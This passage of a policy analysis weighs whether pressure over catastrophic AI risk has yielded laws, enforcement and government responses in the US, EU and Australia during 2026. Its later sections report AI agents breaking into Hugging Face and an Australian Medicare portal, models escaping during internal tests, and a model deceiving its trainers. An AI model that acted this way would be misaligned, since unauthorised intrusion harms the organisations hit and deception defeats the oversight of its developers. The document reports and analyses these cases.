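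Anthropic's role also complicates the advocates' story, because it paid for much of the safety side's work and is itself a frontier developer. White's tracker, Citation Needed, lists Public First's two main super PACs as supporting candidates favourable to the AI industry. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules, and it has backed state laws that bind it as well as its rivals. But it also has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors, and a network that depends on its money would find it hard to campaign for a halt to frontier development. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds in making all AI money a political liability, including Anthropic's, Public First will have to find other donors or stop being useful to candidates.

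### What Congress would have to do

The election would count as leverage for a movement on catastrophic AI risk if it changed how members of Congress vote on frontier AI. Democrats have already promised to be active on AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive. Hearings and subpoenas can uncover useful facts, but members of Congress risk very little by using them.

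A recorded vote on a binding rule, such as mandatory outside testing of frontier models, would be better evidence. The Democrats to watch are those who took Leading the Future's help, such as McAdams, Moskowitz and Jimmy Panetta. Panetta said after the election that federal legislation must preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Republicans would matter even more, because a bill needs their votes to reach 60 in the Senate and to override a possible veto. The result would count as a pass if several Republicans who had opposed such a rule before November 2026 voted for it in 2027, and if those facing close races were more likely to switch than those in safe seats. That pattern would suggest fear of voters, because alarm about the summer's AI attacks should affect both groups.

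It would be a failure if Congress limited what data centres can add to household bills and restricted chatbots for children, then overrode state laws on frontier AI without replacing them with an equally strong federal rule. Most voters in the exit polls might be satisfied, and nearly every candidate who ran against Big Tech could claim to have kept a promise.

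## Laws, bills and enforcement

Politicians can talk about AI for years without making any rules. They have talked about catastrophic AI risk much more than they have introduced bills on it, and enforcement has lagged behind the bills.

### What members of Congress say

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that forty members of Congress have talked publicly about AGI or loss of control, a count taken from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. A majority is 268 of 535 members, about 2.7 doublings away (log₂(268/40)). If the count keeps doubling every 5.5 months, the reported rate, it would reach a majority in autumn 2027.

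But according to the essay, only a handful of members had discussed these subjects in early 2023. If a handful means five, the count doubled three times in about 40 months, or once every 13 months. Doubling every 5.5 months since early 2023 would have produced more members than Congress has seats, so the faster rate can only describe a recent spurt. At the slower rate, a majority is about three years away.

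The faster rate can't last long, because all 535 members would have spoken in under two years. Such growth usually slows as fewer people are left to join. If it follows a standard S-shaped curve that ends with every member speaking, reaching half of Congress would take 18 to 20 months. Some members may never speak, and interest can also fade. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that the Senate held three closed briefings for all senators and nine AI forums during the 2023–2024 Congress, then paid the subject little attention until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed people in 2026.

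*What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, existential risk and competition with China. The scores are noisy, as the author admits, although spot checks found few invented quotes. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members. The study names 21 who take AGI seriously, and describes seven of those as worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. A member with that worry could easily vote to speed up AGI. One of the seven is Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska senator whom Public First supported in November.

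The members of Congress who worry most about AI safety may have been the easiest to interest, because they have technical backgrounds that most of their colleagues lack. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning.

A commenter on the study who had recently started working in politics warned against treating speeches as votes. The commenter wrote that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests, and that every bill has flaws they can use as an excuse to oppose it. A House hearing in June 2025 shows how wide the gap between speeches and votes can be. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting a rogue AI army (US Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking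 up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many on the committee. According to the same article, Congress still looked ready to stop states from regulating AI for a decade.

Members were still asking such questions the following spring. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Carrier Management (2026). It matters that a conservative asked this in front of colleagues, but asking a question carries little political risk.

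### ControlAI in Canada and Britain

ControlAI asks legislators to sign a public statement about the danger. The CeSIA essay credits ControlAI's only employee in Canada, Samuel Buteau, with triggering Canada's parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The claim is plausible, though it comes from an admirer of ControlAI's methods. If true, it would be a rare case in which we can trace a parliament's action to one campaign. A hearing counts for more than a signature because it takes up parliamentary time, but it doesn't restrict any company.

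By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is about 7% of the Commons and Lords combined, close to the share of Congress in the American tracker. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules on the companies building the most powerful models. More than two years after it won power, the government hadn't introduced a frontier AI bill.

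ControlAI was therefore only asking ministers to keep a promise they had already made, and they still have not kept it. British governments control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a hundred sympathetic backbenchers and peers can't pass much without them. If the government did introduce a bill, the signatures would help to explain it only if ministers had changed course because of pressure from their own MPs rather than an incident abroad.

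### Bills to test or ban

The bill in Congress closest to meeting the delivery test is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers to have frontier systems evaluated before deployment for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people running it. Developers that didn't comply would face penalties. The CeSIA essay credits Hawley with introducing the bill while his own party's administration was moving in the opposite direction. That makes him a good example of a champion, but the bill would need a majority to pass, not only a champion in each party.

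In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal body had set rules. Companies that broke the ban would lose the right to do business, and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also create a cabinet-level agency to enforce it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

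At first it was unclear whether the bill had been formally introduced. Common Dreams said Sanders and Casar had introduced it, but Axios reported the same day that nobody had released the full text. About a week later, another Common Dreams article quoted Sanders as saying he would "soon be introducing" such legislation. Even so, the announcement brought a protest demand into Congress. The bill can't count as leverage until members who would rather avoid the subject have to vote on it.

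On the day of the announcement, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Bills like this let members of Congress respond to alarming news without confronting the industry.

A more serious attempt came from the Senate, where Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). People close to the talks said Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely prompted them, and thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a law before the midterms. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory national requirements. Congress did not pass a comprehensive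 federal law before the election. If such talks do lead to one, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was voters, Coxon's resignation or industry lobbying.

Congress has found it easier to legislate on harms that people can picture. The law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only one enacted law as of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. A bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue had passed the Senate, and a package on children's online safety had passed the House. None of these measures addresses catastrophic risk.

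Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are trying to connect a popular grievance to frontier AI with one of the bills on Steptoe's list. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passes laws on several subjects, including federal review of AI products before release. This follows McCoy's theory of coalitions. We could test the theory by seeing whether the sponsors would drop the review in exchange for cheaper electricity.

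### Pre-emption

The clearest legislative win for critics of the AI industry is still the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Under the moratorium, states that regulated AI would have risked losing federal broadband funds. Days before the vote, the Senate parliamentarian wanted the wording to make clear that only a new $500 million fund was at stake, not the whole $42.5 billion programme. Transformer pointed out that this would make it much cheaper for California and New York to defy the moratorium.

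An industry-friendly group that Meta funds said it was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements for the moratorium. Republican opponents included Senators Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes a legislator who refuses to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but who mainly complains about taking power from the states. Organised pressure probably defeated the moratorium, but much of it came from defenders of states' rights and children's safety.

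The win didn't end the campaign for pre-emption. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new language within five months. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House then proposed a light national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, none of these is a statute.

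Pressure from Washington can weaken state AI laws even without a federal law that overrides them. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI Act, and replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

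Four months later, Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Nobody has shown that AI decided the race, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning. He says he will reintroduce the bill in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The leading federal bill has moved towards the states' position. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft that proposed pre-empting state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would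 cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace this ceiling with a minimum standard, allowing state laws more protective than the bill to stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this as one in a series of setbacks for the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

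Leicht complains that Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked Trahan over a bill with real safety gains. The group's defenders could reply that holding out produced a better bill, but the change of House majority explains the rewrite at least as well as the advertisements do. The rewrite came 16 days after Democrats won the House, when Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. A draft from before 3 November that already included the floor would be much better evidence that the group's pressure worked.

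The rewritten bill will also be hard to enact. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. President Trump, who has preferred voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, even if every Democrat voted to override. The obvious offer for the industry to make is to accept audits and incident reports in return for restoring the ceiling, and Democrats who want a law may be tempted to agree.

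Lawmakers may lose time deciding who should write AI legislation. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a select committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress during AI incidents.

### What existing laws require

California and New York have laws on frontier developers, and the EU has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reprints the European Commission's account of who must comply, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission's powers and fines. The EU row in the table covers the most powerful models, whose providers have duties beyond the transparency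 and copyright rules for all general-purpose models.

| Law | Who is bound | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
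| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, keep the model safe and secure, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement a year later; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

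A company with €30 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €900 million under the EU rules, enough to affect a decision about a release. A single $1 million fine in California would barely matter to the same company, although a lawsuit could embarrass it and force it to hand over documents.

California added two laws in 2026. SB 813 makes a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with deadlines at the start of 2028 and 2029. Much of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, has now become law through separate bills. SB 53 revived its provisions on published safety plans and whistleblower protection, and the two new laws start to build a system of outside checks. But California still does not require a means of emergency shutdown. LaCasse reports that Ted Lieu wants federal law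 to require one.

Organised pressure partly explains these laws, but most of it came from the policy community, whose insiders helped to shape the EU's AI Act. In California, Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53. Only SB 53 became law, and it had the support of at least one frontier company, Anthropic. Nothing comparable to the data centre ballots preceded any of these laws. A mass movement could still matter later, by defending them against pre-emption or by imposing political consequences on a weak regulator.

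### Whether any law could stop a dangerous model

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The laws can punish a company that hides an incident or breaks its own published plan. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it can still release a dangerous model. Its disclosures might alert legislators or insurers in time, but only if someone with the power to act reads them.

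The EU has much stronger powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

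But a recall applies only to the European market. An American company could lose its European customers and still keep training the same model at home, or use it internally to build the next one. Losing those customers would be expensive, so the threat of a recall may still influence what companies build. It would be least effective against a company that cared more about reaching superintelligence first than about European revenue.

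The AI Act also has a gap at the testing stage, where loss of control is most likely to start. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts doubt that it covers agents that escaped during internal tests. But a Commission official argued that it can apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the Commission can act after an escape that does damage in Europe, but preventing the escape would still mostly be up to the company.

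### Enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, which fits with Borak (2026), who reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late.

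The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies concerned summaries of their training data and compliance with copyright rules, according to Mondaq. A separate set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, so the safety investigation looks smaller than the number in news reports suggests. The Commission didn't say at first who had received the safety questions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Publishers and artists have a well-organised interest in the copyright questions, and the safety questions followed several hacking incidents, so neither set is good evidence that a movement against catastrophic risk made the Commission act.

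According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company can decline a simple request about an AI system but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, by contrast, the law lets the Commission require documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction at that point.

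Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, thought industry warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing. She added that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. That is a sensible standard, but the law leaves her officials to apply it when a company disagrees.

Staffing will limit what the European Commission's AI Office can check. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If both figures are right, the office has about one safety specialist for each company that received the copyright requests. It has also appointed an Oxford computer scientist as lead scientific adviser to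 support testing.

Outsiders can help enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool that lets people who work with AI developers securely report violations, and another that lets anybody complain about certain AI systems. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. For a campaign group, a well-documented complaint is probably more useful than another open letter, because it gives the office something specific to investigate.

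The head of CeSIA expects enforcement to be weak without political pressure. His precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which he thinks the Commission has barely used its stronger powers. He concedes that an early fine could make companies less cooperative, so a few months of questions don't yet show that the AI Office is timid.

### Delay in Europe

The EU has meanwhile postponed another part of the AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems such as AI that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. These rules require good data, human oversight and documentation. An amending law moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for the others.

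Organised pressure may have helped here too, but it came from industry. In June 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called for a pause in applying the AI Act. It later asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The postponement is only weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the high-risk rules mostly concern nearer harms and the frontier rules took effect on time. It is more relevant to O'Sullivan's charge that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The EU went ahead with rules on the most powerful models while delaying protection for job applicants and patients, as he might have predicted. But it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes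 amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a dangerous general-purpose model. The EU has therefore hardly neglected present harms in general, though it seems to act faster on those that provoke disgust than on those whose regulation creates paperwork for many businesses.

### Readings for leverage and delivery

Critics of the industry have shown much more leverage in blocking laws, most clearly in the 99–1 vote, than in passing them. The floor in Trahan's bill is the best test in Congress, because it would deny the industry something it has sought since 2025. The critics will have met that test if a law keeps both the floor and the audits through negotiations with Senate Republicans, and some of those senators say that pressure at home decided their votes. Utah offers a smaller test that could come sooner.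 If its legislature passes Fiefia's bill in 2027 despite the same White House objection, something other than the bill's merits will have changed.

Democrats giving up the floor to get a bill signed would be a failure, as would more states following Colorado in weakening their laws before a court required it. The election gave Democrats full control of six more states. If none of them passes a new frontier law by the end of 2027, that would also be a bad sign, because Republicans in Washington would not be solely to blame.

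Delivery requires an official to use one of these laws against a company that objects. The AI Office would take a useful first step if it tested a frontier model itself and ordered the developer to fix a safety problem. It would pass if it kept a model off the European market until the developer had fixed the problem, provided the developer didn't release the model everywhere else. A penalty under California's SB 53 for hiding an incident would show that the state checks what companies tell it, but not that it can stop a release.

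August 2027 is a fair date for a first judgement, because the AI Office will have had its powers for a year and older models will also have to comply. If by then the Office has fined companies over copyright summaries but never formally evaluated a model for loss of control, the EU will have an AI regulator but will not have passed the delivery test.

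## How governments and companies responded to the incidents of 2026

Advocates who can't get a strict law passed, or an existing one enforced, sometimes hope for a warning shot. Three events in 2026 came close. In spring, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with alarming hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September, Australians learned that in June another OpenAI agent had got into a government website for Medicare, their public health insurance scheme. None of these events is known to have killed anyone.

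### What people must already believe

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, thinks most incidents will achieve nothing by themselves. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025), she sets three conditions for an effective warning shot. It must give people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, they must be able to recognise it quickly, and it must point to a suitable next step.

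She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still listening start debating end-of-life care.

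ChatGPT did work as a warning shot for Elmore herself. She knew the arguments that machines would struggle with language, so when one held a conversation, she left her job in another field to campaign. The response to an Anthropic experiment in which a model deceived the people training it disappointed her. AI safety researchers had long said that such a result would be a reason to shut everything down, but when it came, they argued about what it meant.

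*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* takes a more hopeful view of shocks. Its author ignored an unhealthy habit for months, then changed it almost immediately after a blood test showed high triglycerides. But the author already knew what the result meant and what to do about it, so the story fits Elmore's conditions fairly well.

Accidents have produced safety rules in other industries. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a federal agency to control the airspace. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In both cases people understood the danger at once and the remedy was fairly obvious. Aviation officials already knew that air traffic control needed modernising, and the Soviet Union had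 just shown the danger of a government keeping quiet about a reactor accident. Both accidents also killed people, so they are a poor guide to how governments respond to a near miss.

Near misses can make people less careful. A commenter on Elmore's essay says that investigators of industrial disasters usually find a string of earlier warnings. Nothing terrible followed those warnings at the time, so people with a reason to ignore them concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Another commenter suggests that advocates keep finished proposals ready for when politicians are paying attention. That seems wise, since a minister who wants to act within a month will use whatever proposal is available.

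### Claude Mythos Preview

Officials mostly took Mythos as a reason to improve their own computer security. The Australian government warned its agencies of a "vulnerability storm". It told them to fix long-neglected basics and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* makes the agencies themselves responsible for this work. Cyber Daily reports that security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave similar advice on AI-driven attacks, such as patching software faster and rehearsing for a breach. This advice is sensible, but it includes no requests or requirements for the companies that build the models.

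In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that relied on voluntary efforts. The order came after Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mythos caused it. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials kept the resulting framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies.

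In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right demanded that the administration publish the voluntary framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules, and that the public should be able to oversee any government review of frontier models. LaCasse reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to get the framework. Five months after Mythos, American campaigners were still trying to find out what the government had asked companies to do.

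Elmore's first condition helps explain this response. The head of CeSIA lists five beliefs that he finds almost completely absent among AI policymakers, including that companies can't reliably control their own systems. An official who doesn't believe this will hear about Mythos, worry about criminals getting a better tool, and want software patched and perhaps access to the model restricted. The head of CeSIA describes the attention that followed Anthropic's June release of Fable 5, a powerful model, as a brief window in which policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks.

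### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack should have been harder to misread, because no criminal was involved. OpenAI's agents probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack. The number of agents involved therefore emerged six weeks after the attack, which is slow by Elmore's standard of quick recognition.

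On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and other members of Congress (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Their letter calls the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and says Congress must act before a much larger catastrophe. It also has a paragraph on unemployment. The copy on Casar's website lists 19 people, all Democrats. One of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is a delegate who can't vote on final passage of a bill. The other 18 make up about 4% of the House.

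A month later, Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and had made college sports its top priority. JB Branch of Public Citizen complained that no federal agency was capable of investigating serious AI incidents. In aviation, such an agency investigates crashes and recommends safety changes. Without one for AI, the public has to rely on companies to investigate themselves or invite outsiders to do it.

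Republican Senator Josh Hawley had more power than the letter's signatories because he could use a Senate subcommittee to investigate. A letter requires almost nothing of its signatories, but an investigation by a senator from the president's party can at least cause a company trouble. In September, according to LaCasse, Hawley told Altman that OpenAI's conduct was "reckless" and gave him until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The same month, Senator Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of both parties with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack. Sanders also announced his proposed ban on superintelligence.

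The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was also looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. If so, the attack did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

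OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national rules. On 9 September, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would also work towards global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI may be sincere, but a company would also take this position if it expected rules anyway and wanted to influence them, or if it wanted one federal law instead of many state laws.

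By early December, almost five months after the attack, Congress had passed no law that would bind OpenAI if a similar attack happened again. The rules with the most force originated before the attack. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic using powers from a 2024 law. California's two new laws on AI auditors and assessors began as bills introduced in 2025, so the attack can at most have helped them pass. Both cases support the advice to have a proposal ready. From January, Democrats will control both houses of Congress, so Casar's allies will no longer need a Republican speaker to call the hearings they asked for.

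### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident led to the strongest promise of regulation, though it did the least apparent damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first months from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
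| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
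| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations and announces an AI safety regulator |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. If Australia had already had a 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in New York's RAISE Act, and the clock had started on 12 August, the deadline would have cut the second delay to three days but would not have shortened the first. Governments also need to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a breach. Within the Australian government, news of the breach took about another nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

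White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the October hearing and described new internal measures. Pearlman (2026) points out in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman's absence spared the company some publicity. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches.

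Australia's planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would assess AI models. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time would probably get some protection from penalties, which should make them less inclined to hide a breach.

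This was a real change of policy. In late 2025, the government had rejected a standalone AI law, as The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported, and left existing regulators to handle AI harms in their own areas. As late as July 2026, a member of the government said that AI safety would be the job of "every relevant agency and regulator", according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). But some of the November package was already under way. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) shows that ministers were promising new AI guardrails weeks before they knew of the breach. The single regulator is the part of the package most plausibly due to the incident.

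The beliefs and demands that Elmore asks for were also in place. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate committee, had called for a dedicated AI law covering general-purpose models. In August 2025, the advocacy group Australians for AI Safety publicised a survey in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), in which 80% of experts judged the government's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents inadequate. Ten months later, an agent took an unauthorised action against the government. Nobody has shown that ministers had either document in mind when they changed their minds, but a proposed response already existed.

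The story was also easy to follow. A foreign company's software had got into a public health website, and the company had known for weeks without telling anyone. A reporting rule was an almost automatic response. But Australia might also have moved faster than the United States because its government has a majority in the lower house, no state laws to pre-empt, and no frontier companies of its own to protect. One comparison between two countries can't separate these explanations.

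Australia has promised to make companies report AI breaches, but for now companies still decide for themselves whether to do so, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Some of the recommendations the government accepted ask officials only to "consider" a change. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach. Australian police said they had not opened an investigation, and the reason they gave was that nobody had formally reported a crime, not that the breach was legal.

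### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed a voluntary accord. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes its four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they hack anything. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems. These layers address the summer's incidents, in which companies took days or months to notice what their agents had done.

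But none of the layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will write their own minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

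A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. According to Arnold & Porter, a company that breaks its commitments could face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it has misled investors. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and courts could come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed. This would make the accord more useful than its critics expect. But enforcement depends on someone finding out that a company broke its word, so it matters whether the auditors' reports become public.

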